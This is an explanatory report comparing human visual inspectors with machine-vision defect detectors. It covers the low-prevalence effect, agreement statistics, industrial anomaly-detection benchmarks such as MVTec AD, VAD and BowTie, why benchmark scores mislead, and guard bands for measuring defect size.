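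The inspectors performed significantly better than the machine, which could locate most faults but was less consistent at deciding which were bad enough to reject. Still, the inspectors did not perform well. Aust and Pons (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies*, report that only 56.8% of the inspectors in the 1983 study found nicks and dents, and that 24.8% of those who did then judged them acceptable. That leaves 42.7% who correctly rejected the part, or a miss rate of about 57%. (Aust and Pons give 42.7% as the share who got it wrong, which does not fit their other two figures.) Drury later concluded, in See and colleagues, that neither unaided people nor full automation was effective.

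Aust and Pons ran a similar comparison on compressor blades from aircraft engines. They recruited 50 people from an engine maintenance company. Eighteen of them inspected parts every day, and the others were engineers and assembly workers with some inspection experience.

| Task | Sample | People's accuracy | Machine's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of removed blades | 118 images | 76.2% | 48.8% (image-processing software) |
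| Photographs taken inside the engine | 20 images | 63.8% | 47.4% (prototype AI) |
| Blades held in the hand | 26 blades | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) |

On the photographs of removed blades, the software found 42.2% of the defects and rejected 27.8% of the good blades. People found more of nearly every type of defect, but they also rejected more good blades than the software did. Aust and Pons deliberately included many borderline defects, so both people and the software were probably less accurate than they would be on an ordinary mix of blades. The researchers had written the software to find damage on the blades' edges, and it often missed dents elsewhere. The software was also given only single images, whereas in practice it would get a video of each blade from several angles. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people compare with current models.

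Newer papers often do not compare models and human inspectors directly. *DualFusionNet* compares its model's accuracy of 99.74% with detection rates of 60% to 75% that other publications report for textile inspectors. Those inspectors did not judge the model's test images, so the gap could be partly due to the test images being easier.

Inspectors' errors can also distort a model's measured accuracy when their labels are treated as correct. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) describes a model that missed 6 of 96 defective sensors. Most of the sensors it appeared to reject wrongly had faint defects that the inspectors had overlooked, so counting them as false rejects made the model look worse than it was. Re-examining only the parts on which the model and the inspectors disagree would overstate the model's accuracy, because it would never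 reveal the defects that both had missed.

### Rare defects

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. If factory inspectors behaved the same way and 1% of incoming parts were defective, they would miss 3,000 defective parts per million inspected. A manufacturer who had tested them on a half-defective batch would expect them to miss only 700.

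Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes. They used signal detection theory, which treats an inspector much like a model with a score and a threshold. Each part makes some impression of being defective, and the inspector rejects it if the impression is strong enough. The ability to tell defective parts from good ones is called sensitivity, or d′:

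d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false reject rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, when targets became rare. But the threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, meaning that people needed stronger evidence to report a target.

This may help to explain the weapons inspectors' high false reject rate, since people who know they are being tested may expect many defects and reject anything doubtful. The inspectors' detection rate of 85% and false reject rate of 35% give a d′ of about 1.42. If they raised their thresholds until they rejected only 10% of good parts, their miss rate would, by the formula, rise from 15% to about 44%. At a false reject rate of 5%, it would be about 59%. These are rough estimates, because the formula assumes that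 the impressions from good and defective parts follow bell curves of equal width, and the calculation treats 82 inspectors as one. They still show why a plant should not combine the miss rate from a test with the much lower false reject rate from its production line.

Experience does not seem to protect against the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workflow over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers think rarity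 might account for about half of the missed cancers.

Older evidence from factories is consistent with this. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a "fault rate effect", in which detection falls with each successive re-inspection. See and colleagues cite Drury's view that people become ineffective at finding defects when only about one part in a million is defective.

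The size of the effect on a particular line is hard to predict. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. Many factory defects are rarer than that, and the threshold shifted more as the gap between the two target rates grew. But the effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which rarely happens in a factory. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

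People can be worse at detecting a rare type of defect even if defects in general are common. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) examined a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Game players are not trained inspectors, but the result suggests that inspectors could often miss critical defects, which may be the rarest type on a line.

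Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people give up searching sooner when they rarely find anything. In *No stone unturned*, however, people who turned virtual cubes around to look for a letter missed more targets when targets were rare, even though they searched no faster. That task is closer to handling a part than looking at a picture is. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses to lapses of attention. Giving inspectors more time will not help if their minds are elsewhere. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, and proposes adding probes to the search task. A factory could similarly mix known defective parts into the flow, provided it reliably removes them afterwards.

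### Time, pace and the list of defects

See and colleagues recommend no more than two hours of continuous inspection. *DualFusionNet* repeats a much shorter limit from the textile literature, which says that fatigue affects performance after 10 to 30 minutes. The right limit probably depends on the task, so a plant would do better to compare its inspectors' miss rates early and late in a shift than to adopt either figure.

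According to See and colleagues, inspectors miss defects when they have too little time per part and reject good parts when they have too much. Error rates measured in a test therefore apply only at the pace of that test. An inspector who spends a minute on a foil tab in an experiment would probably miss more defects if a conveyor allowed five seconds.

Looking for more kinds of defect also makes each one harder to find. Schlegel and Beneke found in *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* that people did better when they searched for one type of flaw than for three. *Task complexity in visual inspection* (1986) found that adding fault types mainly hurt the search, while applying different standards to different faults mainly affected the decision. There was no significant difference in performance between the 18 quality-control workers and the 48 students in that experiment.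 This gives some support to using results from students, although a modest difference could go undetected with so few workers.

### Unclear acceptance criteria

An inspector who finds a mark still has to decide whether it is a defect. On the foil tabs, for example, whether a fold was acceptable depended on its size. Lens inspectors have to judge marks against tolerance limits that sometimes change, which *Quality control in the optical industry* (2023) links to insecurity and stress. See looked into weapons parts that had needed special exceptions and found problems that included unclear procedures and inspectors relying on historical guidance.

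Standards can also drift without anyone deciding to change them. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As clear examples of one category became rarer, people began to include milder ones. An inspector who gets no feedback might likewise start rejecting marks that were once acceptable, which would be the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

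PharmTech (2010) describes a company that usually rejected 2% to 5% of its medicine vials for spots on the stoppers. Over several weeks, the reject rate rose to more than 20%. Worse stoppers or stricter inspectors could each cause such a rise, and the two causes cannot be told apart from the reject rate alone. Re-inspecting a fixed set of reference vials would show whether the inspectors had become stricter, because the condition of those vials is known.

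### Measuring a plant's own inspectors

Manufacturers test inspectors with an attribute agreement study. Several inspectors judge the same parts at least twice, in a different order each time, without knowing their earlier answers or anyone else's. The study compares each inspector's verdicts with their own earlier ones, the other inspectors' verdicts and the known correct answers. In the textile-printing data in Minitab's *Example of Attribute Agreement Analysis*, inspectors agreed with their own earlier verdicts on 86% to 100% of samples. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) relates detection to crack size. Five people read the same simulated X-ray images twice, about a week apart, and the two inexperienced readers did worse than the other three.

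The aircraft-engine workers agreed with themselves 82.5% of the time but with each other only 15.4%. The second figure may make the disagreement look worse than it is, because agreement studies usually count a part as agreed only if everyone gives the same verdict. If 50 people each judged 95% of parts correctly and independently, all 50 would agree on only about 8% of them.

Even two inspectors who guess will agree on some parts by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two inspectors judge the same 100 parts, with these invented results:

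| | Inspector 2 rejects | Inspector 2 accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 rejects | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Inspector 1 accepts | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

They agree on 82 parts. If each had rejected the same number of parts at random, they would both reject 0.20 × 0.22, or 4.4%, and both accept 0.80 × 0.78, or 62.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 66.8%. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved:

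κ = (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Minitab's *What is kappa?* cites guidance from the Automotive Industry Action Group that 0.75 or more is good, and adds that values such as 0.90 are preferable. A version called Fleiss's kappa covers more than two inspectors. In an example from Quality Magazine, two inspectors agreed 74.3% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.356. The magazine suggests clearer acceptance standards, better lighting, training and boundary samples, which are physical examples of parts at the limit of what is acceptable.

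Kappa depends on the mix of parts in the test. If an inspector misses 10% of defective parts and rejects 10% of good ones, kappa between the inspector and the correct answers is 0.80 when half the test parts are defective, which meets the guidance, but only 0.43 when 5% are defective. Kappa also gives equal weight to missed defects and false rejects. Two inspectors who overlook the same defects can have a kappa of 1 with each other. To compare inspectors with a model, a plant needs each inspector's miss rate and false reject rate against the correct answers, listed by defect type.

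### Defects nobody listed

Miss rates cover only the defects that the experimenters put in the test. An inspector might also notice a stain that isn't in any specification, or ask why a whole batch looks duller than usual. Engineers who look into the dullness could then find a worn tool or a contaminated bath before many parts are out of tolerance. A one-class detector can also flag an unfamiliar mark, but someone still has to find out whether it matters and where it came from.

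Aust and Pons give some evidence for this flexibility. The same people could inspect photographs, views inside an engine and blades held in the hand, whereas each machine could do only the task it was built for. People also coped with dirty blades better than the AI, which sometimes marked harmless deposits as defects. People tended to find the more dangerous types of damage most often, and Aust and Pons suggest they may have used their knowledge of what a defect does to an engine.

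None of this measures how often inspectors notice something that is not on their list. The Association for Advancing Automation's *The Case for Machine Vision vs. Human Vision* argues that people looking for specific faults on a circuit board will probably miss any other kind. The association represents the automation industry, which gains from that conclusion, but the experiments on multiple fault types make it plausible. The inspectors See observed at one weapons plant searched for one defect at a time to improve detection, which may make them less likely to notice anything else. A manufacturer could test this by including a few parts with unlisted defects in an agreement study, and by checking old reject notes and process complaints for problems that an inspector reported first.

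## Benchmark tests compared with tests on production images

To decide whether a model can match its inspectors, a manufacturer needs the model's error rates as well as theirs. Most published evidence on models comes from benchmarks, which are public sets of labelled images that researchers use to compare methods. In many benchmarks, researchers made the defects by hand in a laboratory. Models with almost perfect scores on such images have often done much worse on images from production lines.

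### MVTec AD

*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) describes MVTec AD as the most widely used benchmark for industrial anomaly detection. Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues introduced it in *MVTec AD* (2019) while working at MVTec, a machine-vision software company. The dataset contains 5,354 images of five kinds of texture, such as leather and carpet, and ten kinds of object, such as bottles and screws. The 3,629 training images show only good items, and the 1,725 test images show both good and defective ones.

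The MVTec AD dataset contains 73 types of defect, including scratches, dents, contamination and missing parts. Researchers damaged the items by hand, tried to make the defects look like those from real production, and photographed them under tightly controlled lighting. Earlier public datasets mostly covered textures with simple defects, so MVTec AD gave researchers a much broader shared test. But it has only about five types of defect for each kind of item, whereas a production line may have more than 20.

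By 2024, the best models had an image-level AUROC, based on one score for each whole image, above 99.9% on MVTec AD, according to Baitieva and colleagues. Scores this high no longer separate good models from slightly better ones. Each kind of item has about 115 test images on average. If 30 show good items and 85 show defective ones, there are 2,550 pairs of one good and one defective item. A model with an AUROC of 99.9% ranks two or three of these pairs in the wrong order, and a model with 99.7% seven or eight. A single good item with an odd speck of dust could account for the difference.

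### The Valeo and Intel study

Baitieva and colleagues, of the car-parts maker Valeo and the chip maker Intel, tested eight one-class detectors on eight other datasets covering 49 kinds of item. One of the datasets was the Valeo Anomaly Dataset (VAD), which Baitieva, Hurych and colleagues (2024, *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images*) collected from a working production line. Its 5,000 images all show the same product, a round piezoelectric element with two soldered wires.

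A good part can have small scratches and slightly bent wires. The more than 20 types of defect include physical damage, such as cracks and burns, and "logical" defects, such as a missing wire or a wire soldered in the wrong place, where each component may look normal by itself. The test set has 1,000 good parts and 1,000 defective ones.

The eight detectors work in different ways. PatchCore compares each patch of an image with a memory bank of patches from good parts. RD4AD trains a "student" network to reproduce the features of a fixed "teacher" network on good parts, and treats a poor match on a new part as a sign of a defect. MMR learns to fill in hidden pieces of an image. CSFlow and MSFlow estimate how likely an image's features are for a good part. DRAEM, GLASS and SimpleNet learn to tell good images from artificial anomalies.

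The researchers trained a separate model for each kind of item, shrank all images to 256 by 256 pixels and used the same pretrained network wherever they could. They trained each model for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training images), so the test results could not influence when training stopped.

The paper's main measure of practical value is PG2 ("presorted good at 2%"), the share of good parts that a model accepts when its threshold lets through 2% of the defective ones. On VAD, that threshold is the score below which 20 of the 1,000 defective parts fall. One minus PG2 is the false reject rate at a miss rate of 2%.

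| Model | AUROC on VAD | PG2 on VAD | Good parts rejected at a 2% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.0% | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| MMR | 87.6% | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| RD4AD | 84.7% | 20.1% | 79.9% |
| MSFlow | 84.4% | 26.6% | 73.4% |
| CSFlow | 82.2% | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| GLASS | 79.2% | 10.3% | 89.7% |
| SimpleNet | 69.7% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| DRAEM | 57.7% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

PatchCore had the highest AUROC, but to miss only 2% of defects it would have to reject 83.5% of good parts. GLASS, which had exceeded 99.9% on MVTec AD, did worse than the older PatchCore on both measures. A model that scored parts at random would have a PG2 of 2%, so DRAEM did no better than chance.

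If a line made a million such parts with an incoming defect rate of 1%, PatchCore would accept 200 defective parts and 163,350 good ones at this threshold. If the factory scrapped every rejected part, its shipped defect rate would be 1,223 ppm, six times the rate for the hypothetical Model A, which has the same miss rate but accepts nearly all good parts. If inspectors re-examined the rejected parts instead, they would have about 836,000 to check.

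### How a high AUROC can hide a low PG2

AUROC averages over all thresholds, while PG2 depends on the lowest-scoring defective parts. Suppose 80% of defective parts score higher than every good part, and the model cannot distinguish the other 20% from good parts. A random defective part then scores higher than a random good part with probability 1 if it is in the first group and 0.5 if it is in the second, so the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%.

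To miss only 2% of all defective parts, this model can accept just one in ten of the defective parts that look good to it. Since it can't tell these from good parts, it will also accept only one in ten good parts, so its PG2 is 10%. If only 4% of defective parts looked good to the model, its AUROC would be 98%, but its PG2 would still be only 50%.

The same gap appears in published results, even on MVTec AD. *Flow Mismatching* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 98.7% on that dataset. At a miss rate of 5%, the detector rejects 8.6% of good items. If 1% of the items entering inspection on a production line were defective, about nine in ten of its rejects would be good parts.

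The model with the higher AUROC can also be the wrong choice. On VAD, MMR's AUROC was only 0.4 points lower than PatchCore's, but at the same miss rate MMR accepted 27.6% of good parts and PatchCore accepted 16.5%.

PG2 has weaknesses too. Its threshold is set using the defective test parts, but a factory has to choose its threshold beforehand and may miss more than 2% of defective parts. PG2 can also depend on very few images. In a test set with 50 defective parts, 2% is a single part, so one wrong label could change the result a lot. Like any overall miss rate, PG2 doesn't measure how severe the missed defects are.

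### Why some datasets are harder

VAD shows only one product, so its results could be unusual. The other seven datasets give some idea of how typical they are.

| Dataset | Kinds of item | Origin of defects | PatchCore's AUROC | PatchCore's PG2 | Best PG2 of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTAD (industrial products) | 3 | Production | 95.5% | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| MPDD (metal parts) | 6 | Production | 94.9% | 66.1% | 82.8% |
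| VisA (mixed objects) | 12 | Laboratory | 90.3% | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| VIADUCT, part (mixed objects) | 12 | Production or modelled on it | 86.5% | 49.6% | 53.5% |
| SensumSODF (pills) | 2 | Production | 93.2% | 45.0% | 54.7% |
| Real-IAD, part (mixed objects) | 8 | Laboratory | 91.4% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| MVTec LOCO (assembled objects) | 5 | Laboratory | 84.2% | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| VAD (piezoelectric element) | 1 | Production | 88.0% | 16.5% | 27.6% |

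Even the best average in the table, 82.8%, means rejecting 17.2% of good parts to keep the miss rate at 2%. Production images are not always harder than laboratory ones. PatchCore had its two highest PG2 figures on production datasets and its second lowest on a laboratory one.

The two hardest datasets, VAD and MVTec LOCO, contain many logical defects, which are difficult for detectors that examine small patches of an image. VAD's good parts also vary a lot. An engineer reading a benchmark score should therefore check whether the benchmark's defects and normal variation resemble those on the factory's own line. Even a dataset from a real factory may not be representative. Baitieva and colleagues warn that some production datasets contain only a few defective objects, photographed from different sides.

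### Image resolution

Cameras usually record far more detail than a model processes. Baitieva and colleagues repeated the test at three image sizes on VAD, BTAD and their selection from Real-IAD, which has many small defects. The table shows the PG2 of two models.

| Model and dataset | 128 × 128 pixels | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, Real-IAD | 15.9% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| PatchCore, BTAD | 50.9% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
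| PatchCore, VAD | 11.8% | 16.5% | 21.0% |
| RD4AD, Real-IAD | 27.7% | 46.3% | 51.1% |
| RD4AD, BTAD | 64.5% | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| RD4AD, VAD | 12.9% | 20.1% | 8.8% |

(The study's main text gives PatchCore an average PG2 of 60.0% at the largest size, which does not fit these figures. They average 51.0%.)

Enlarging the images improved PatchCore's results on every dataset, but RD4AD's PG2 on VAD fell by more than half. Each feature in a neural network responds to an area of a fixed number of pixels. In a larger image, a small scratch is easier to detect, but a large defect may no longer fit into that area. The researchers think this is why some models got worse on VAD and BTAD, which have some large defects.

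Larger images also need more memory. At the largest size, PatchCore could be trained on only a quarter of the good images in VAD. A factory that changes the image size therefore needs to measure both error rates again.

### Defective parts among the training images

The "good" parts used to train a one-class detector may include defective ones that inspectors passed by mistake. The study simulated this by replacing 4%, 8% or 16% of the good training images with defective ones, using VAD, SensumSODF and the selection from VIADUCT. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 89.2% with clean data to 87.3%, 86.3% and 84.7%, and its PG2 fell from 37.0% to 26.8% at the 16% level. SimpleNet declined most, with its AUROC falling from 80.4% to 68.8%, while RD4AD's PG2 fell only from 33.1% to 30.6%.

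These contamination levels are probably higher than those in most factories. If 1% of parts are defective and inspectors miss a quarter of those, about 0.25% of the accepted parts will be defective. Contamination of 4% would require a much worse process or inspection. Still, *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* notes that BTAD's training images, which come from industry, include some defective parts.

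In this experiment, most models detected a much larger share of defects with 4% contamination when the threshold allowed 2% of good parts to be rejected. PatchCore's detection rate rose from 56.9% to 87.1%. This result is hard to explain, and the researchers say it needs further investigation. It may be partly because they took the contaminating images from the test set, so the models were not all tested on the same images.

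### Training on real defects

Baitieva and colleagues trained two supervised detectors, DRA and DevNet, on good parts and all 1,000 defective training images from VAD. The detectors did only about as well as PatchCore, which was trained without defective images. DRA had an AUROC of 88.6% and a PG2 of 21.3%, and DevNet had 89.0% and 12.5%.

The 2024 paper that introduced VAD suggests that the choice of method was the problem. In that paper, Baitieva and colleagues also trained an ordinary image classifier and a combined system called SegAD. SegAD divides the image of the part into regions, such as the wires and the solder dots, and summarises the one-class detectors' scores in each region. A further model, trained on good and defective parts, classifies the part from these summaries. They measured false rejects at a miss rate of 5%, which is easier to meet than the 2% in PG2.

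| Method | Defective training images | AUROC on VAD | Good parts rejected at a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0 | 88.3% | 60.4% |
| EfficientAD (one-class) | 0 | 89.1% | 44.5% |
| Image classifier | 100 | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Image classifier | 1,000 | 95.0% | 32.8% |
| SegAD with four one-class detectors | 100 | 92.7% | 36.8% |
| SegAD with four one-class detectors and the classifier | 1,000 | 96.5% | 16.4% |

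With 1,000 defective examples, the classifier was much better than any one-class detector, but with 100 it was worse than PatchCore. The classifier also gave low scores to 165 test parts with types of defect that were not in its training images, so it would miss many new kinds of defect. SegAD scored these parts about the same as other defective parts. Even so, the best system rejected about one good part in six while missing one defective part in twenty.

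### Practices that inflate published scores

More training can make a model worse. In another experiment, Baitieva and colleagues set aside a tenth of VAD's training images as a validation set and stopped training when results on it no longer improved. Stopping early raised SimpleNet's test AUROC from 68.4% after the usual 160 epochs to 82.5% after 12. It also raised RD4AD's from 84.4% to 86.6% and CSFlow's from 81.8% to 84.5%.

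Stopping training early is legitimate if the test images play no part in the decision. But Baitieva and colleagues report that many papers use the test set to decide when to stop, or publish the result of whichever epoch scored best on it. This practice, called test-set leakage, inflates the score because the best of many results is partly luck. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 90% at each of 50 epochs, and chance shifts each measurement with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If the measurements were independent, the highest would average about 92.2%. The inflation would usually be smaller because models from neighbouring epochs are similar.

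Finding the best epoch to report in a paper also requires labelled defects, even if the model trains only on good parts. A factory may not have any, and one with no defective parts could not have known to stop training SimpleNet after 12 epochs.

Cropping the edges off each image before the model processes it, as many methods do, can also raise a score. On MVTec AD, the defects tend to be near the centre, so the edges mostly contribute false rejects. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a recent detector, INP-Former, with its original settings, which shrink each image to 448 by 448 pixels and keep the central 392 by 392, discarding 23% of the picture. In a factory, the model would miss any defect that lies entirely in the discarded area. The Valeo and Intel researchers therefore turned cropping off for every model.

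### The Los Alamos BowTie study

*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, published by Los Alamos National Laboratory and its partners in August 2026, tested 19 detectors on reflective metal parts. The dataset, BowTie, has 1,360 images from ten trays of parts. The defects include gouges, nicks and inclusions (particles on the surface), and some of them look much like reflections. The researchers left out one tray because its colours and zoom did not match the others, and grouped the rest into three colour profiles.

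They trained each model on about 300 good images per profile, chose its threshold on a validation set, and applied that threshold to separate test images. This is closer to factory practice than PG2 is, because the threshold did not come from the test images. The main measure was macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for defective and good parts. F1 for defective parts is 2PR/(P + R), where R is the detection rate and P is the share of rejected parts that are defective.

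CFlow, which estimates how likely an image's features are, had a macro F1 of 0.863 on the first colour profile and 0.170 on the second. The test sets are so small that the published F1 scores reveal how many errors each model made:

| Colour profile | Model | Macro F1 | Defective parts missed | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EfficientAD | 0.872 | 3 of 17 | 3 of 38 |
| 1 | CFlow | 0.863 | 5 of 17 | 1 of 38 |
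| 1 | PatchCore | 0.817 | 3 of 17 | 6 of 38 |
| 2 | EfficientAD | 0.760 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 39 |
| 2 | PatchCore | 0.500 | 1 of 10 | 23 of 39 |
| 2 | CFlow | 0.170 | 0 of 10 | 39 of 39 |
| 3 | PatchCore | 0.820 | 3 of 21 | 7 of 37 |
| 3 | CFlow | 0.721 | 3 of 21 | 13 of 37 |
| 3 | EfficientAD | 0.716 | 5 of 21 | 11 of 37 |

On the second profile, CFlow rejected every part. Its scores for good and defective parts may have overlapped so much that no threshold worked, or the threshold from the validation images may not have suited the test images. Either would produce the same F1 scores. Macro F1 also does not account for the higher cost of an escape. On the first profile, CFlow's macro F1 was almost as high as EfficientAD's, but CFlow missed five defective parts while EfficientAD missed three.

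Small changes to the images also had large and inconsistent effects. Converting them to greyscale lowered CFlow's macro F1 by 0.440 on the first profile and raised it by 0.558 on the second. Enlarging the images to 448 by 448 pixels improved PatchCore on all three profiles.

The study's test sets each contained 10 to 21 defective parts, too few to establish a low miss rate. EfficientAD caught all ten defective parts on the second profile, but a model with a true miss rate of 26% would do that about one time in twenty. The small differences between the leading models may also be due to chance. The training and test images came from the same trays, which made the test easier than production in one respect.

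### The audit of "good" training images

Nearly all the models did worse on BowTie than researchers would expect from cleaner benchmarks. The Los Alamos team suspected that some of the supposedly good training images contributed to the poor results. They ran each model on the good images it had been trained on, removed every image that at least six of the 19 models flagged as defective, and retrained the models.

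| Model | Profile 1, before and after | Profile 2, before and after | Profile 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 0.861 → 0.956 | 0.712 → 0.735 | 0.744 → 0.849 |
| PatchCore | 0.817 → 0.798 | 0.500 → 0.764 | 0.820 → 0.723 |
| CFlow | 0.863 → 0.852 | 0.170 → 0.531 | 0.721 → 0.309 |
| DRAEM | 0.719 → 0.689 | 0.657 → 0.852 | 0.686 → 0.360 |

Some models improved greatly, while others got much worse. One extra error changes macro F1 by about 0.02 on the first profile, so PatchCore's small drop there means little. But CFlow's drop from 0.721 to 0.309 on the third profile is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

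One possible reason is that the flagged images showed both defective parts and good parts with unusual reflections. Removing the defective parts from the training images should help a one-class detector, but removing the good ones could hurt it, because the model then has no examples of those reflections and may reject similar parts. The team used the flags only to decide which images experts should review first, and advises against removing flagged images automatically. This kind of audit can also miss a faint defect that most of the models classify as normal, because fewer than six will flag it.

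### Newer detectors and vision-language models

Newer detectors have narrowed the gap on some production images but have not closed it. Deng tested detectors on ISP-AD, the dataset of screen-printed car parts, with thresholds set using only good parts. Under one lighting arrangement, PatchCore caught 26.3% of small point defects while rejecting 6.7% of good parts. A similar detector that used features from DINOv2, a newer pretrained network, caught 70.7% while rejecting 6.8%. Their AUROCs, which also cover other defect types, were 89.3% and 97.4%, respectively.

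However, the DINOv2 result was unstable. When Deng repeated the test with three random selections of good images for training and setting the threshold, the detection rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, while AUROC varied by only about 0.6 points. The test had only 33 images with point defects. On a separate set of magnetic tiles, another newer network detected 36.5% of defects, about the same as the 37.2% for the older network that PatchCore uses.

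Dinomaly, a detector from 2025, had the highest macro F1 on BowTie when the Los Alamos team combined the three colour profiles. It scored 0.771, compared with 0.740 for EfficientAD and 0.720 for PatchCore. On MVTec AD, however, *Flow Mismatching* reports an AUROC of 99.6% for Dinomaly. Liang and Osorio Rivera found a similar contrast for INP-Former, with an AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD but only 63.4% on its harder successor, MVTec AD 2.

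Vision-language models, which process both images and text, could make inspection easier to set up, because an engineer could describe a defect in words and the model could look for it without training images of the product. *GenAU* (Zhou, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that detects defects, marks where they are and describes them. On the VisA and Real-IAD datasets, it detected defects in products it had not trained on better than other methods built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The defects in both datasets came from a laboratory, so this is weak evidence of how well the model would work in production.

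*AD-Copilot* (2026) reports that general-purpose models of this kind "consistently fall short" in industrial anomaly detection because their training data contains few factory images or precise defect labels. To address this, the paper presents a training set of more than 620,000 examples from 327 industrial categories. More data may not be enough if the acceptance criteria are unclear. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review, points out that a user can name a scratch in a prompt, but the factory still has to decide whether a particular mark is unacceptable on a given material and under a given camera.

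## Tests of how accurately models outline defects

Many specifications permit marks up to a certain size. To apply such a limit, an inspection system has to measure each mark as well as find it, and the measurement depends on which pixels the model labels as part of the mark. A model that finds every scratch can still let defective parts through if it outlines the scratches as shorter than they are.

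### From an outline to a verdict

A typical detector gives each pixel, or each small block of pixels, a score for how abnormal it looks. The software keeps the pixels that score above a threshold and groups those that touch into regions. It then measures the length or area of each region, converts pixels to millimetres and compares the result with the permitted size. Lowering the threshold makes the regions larger, so the threshold affects the measured size of every defect.

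Suppose each pixel covers 0.05 mm and the specification permits scratches up to 0.50 mm long. The station should reject a part with a 0.55 mm scratch, which is 11 pixels long. If the scratch fades towards its ends and the model leaves out one pixel at each end, the remaining nine pixels measure 0.45 mm and the station accepts the part. The opposite error scraps good parts, because one extra pixel at each end makes a permitted 0.45 mm scratch measure 0.55 mm.

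A gap in the outline can cause a larger error. A scratch of 0.80 mm is 16 pixels long. If the middle two pixels fall below the threshold, the software measures two scratches of 0.35 mm and accepts both. To prevent this, engineers often use morphological closing, which fills small gaps between marked pixels. But if two permitted scratches of 0.30 mm lie end to end with a two-pixel gap between them, closing would join them into one scratch of 0.70 mm, and the station would reject a good part.

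Merging can also hide a defect if the rules limit the number of marks. The Bosch station rejects a needle if one image shows more than five tolerable marks. If two of six small marks merge into one that is still within the size limit, the needle passes.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses the scores inside a gap to decide whether to fill it. The software closes gaps along lines at 16 angles, then keeps an added pixel only if its original score was at least 80% of the threshold. A faint stretch of scratch may score that high, while clean metal between two marks probably will not. The method does not help when most of a scratch scores too low. In one sheet-metal image, the detector found the scratch, but only part of it remained after the threshold was applied.

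The score map is also usually much coarser than the photograph. In SuperADD, one cell covers about 26 by 26 pixels of the original image. With 0.05 mm pixels, a cell would be about 1.3 mm wide, more than twice the permitted length of the scratch. Such a map can show that a scratch exists, but it is poorly suited to measuring whether the scratch is 0.45 or 0.55 mm long. *RoBiS* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector's outlines are larger than the true defects because the network shrinks the image during processing.

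### Guard bands

A guard band is a margin between the permitted size and the size at which the station starts rejecting parts, to allow for measurement error. Suppose the errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04 mm. The table compares a station that rejects parts with scratches measuring more than 0.50 mm, the permitted size, with one that rejects them above 0.42 mm.

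| True length | Correct verdict | Share rejected, limit at 0.50 mm | Share rejected, limit at 0.42 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 mm | Accept | Almost none | 0.1% |
| 0.40 mm | Accept | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 0.45 mm | Accept | 10.6% | 77.3% |
| 0.51 mm | Reject | 59.9% | 98.8% |
| 0.55 mm | Reject | 89.4% | 99.9% |

The guard band reduces the share of parts with scratches just over the length limit that the station accepts from about 40% to about 1%, but it also causes the station to reject most parts with 0.45 mm scratches, which are permitted.

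The total cost depends on how many good parts have marks just under the limit. If 200 parts in a million have a 0.55 mm scratch and 2,000 have a 0.45 mm one, the guard band reduces the expected escapes among the 200 from 21 to about 0.1, but raises the false rejects among the 2,000 from about 210 to about 1,550. If scrapping so many good parts is too expensive, the station could send parts that measure between 0.42 and 0.50 mm to someone with a measuring microscope.

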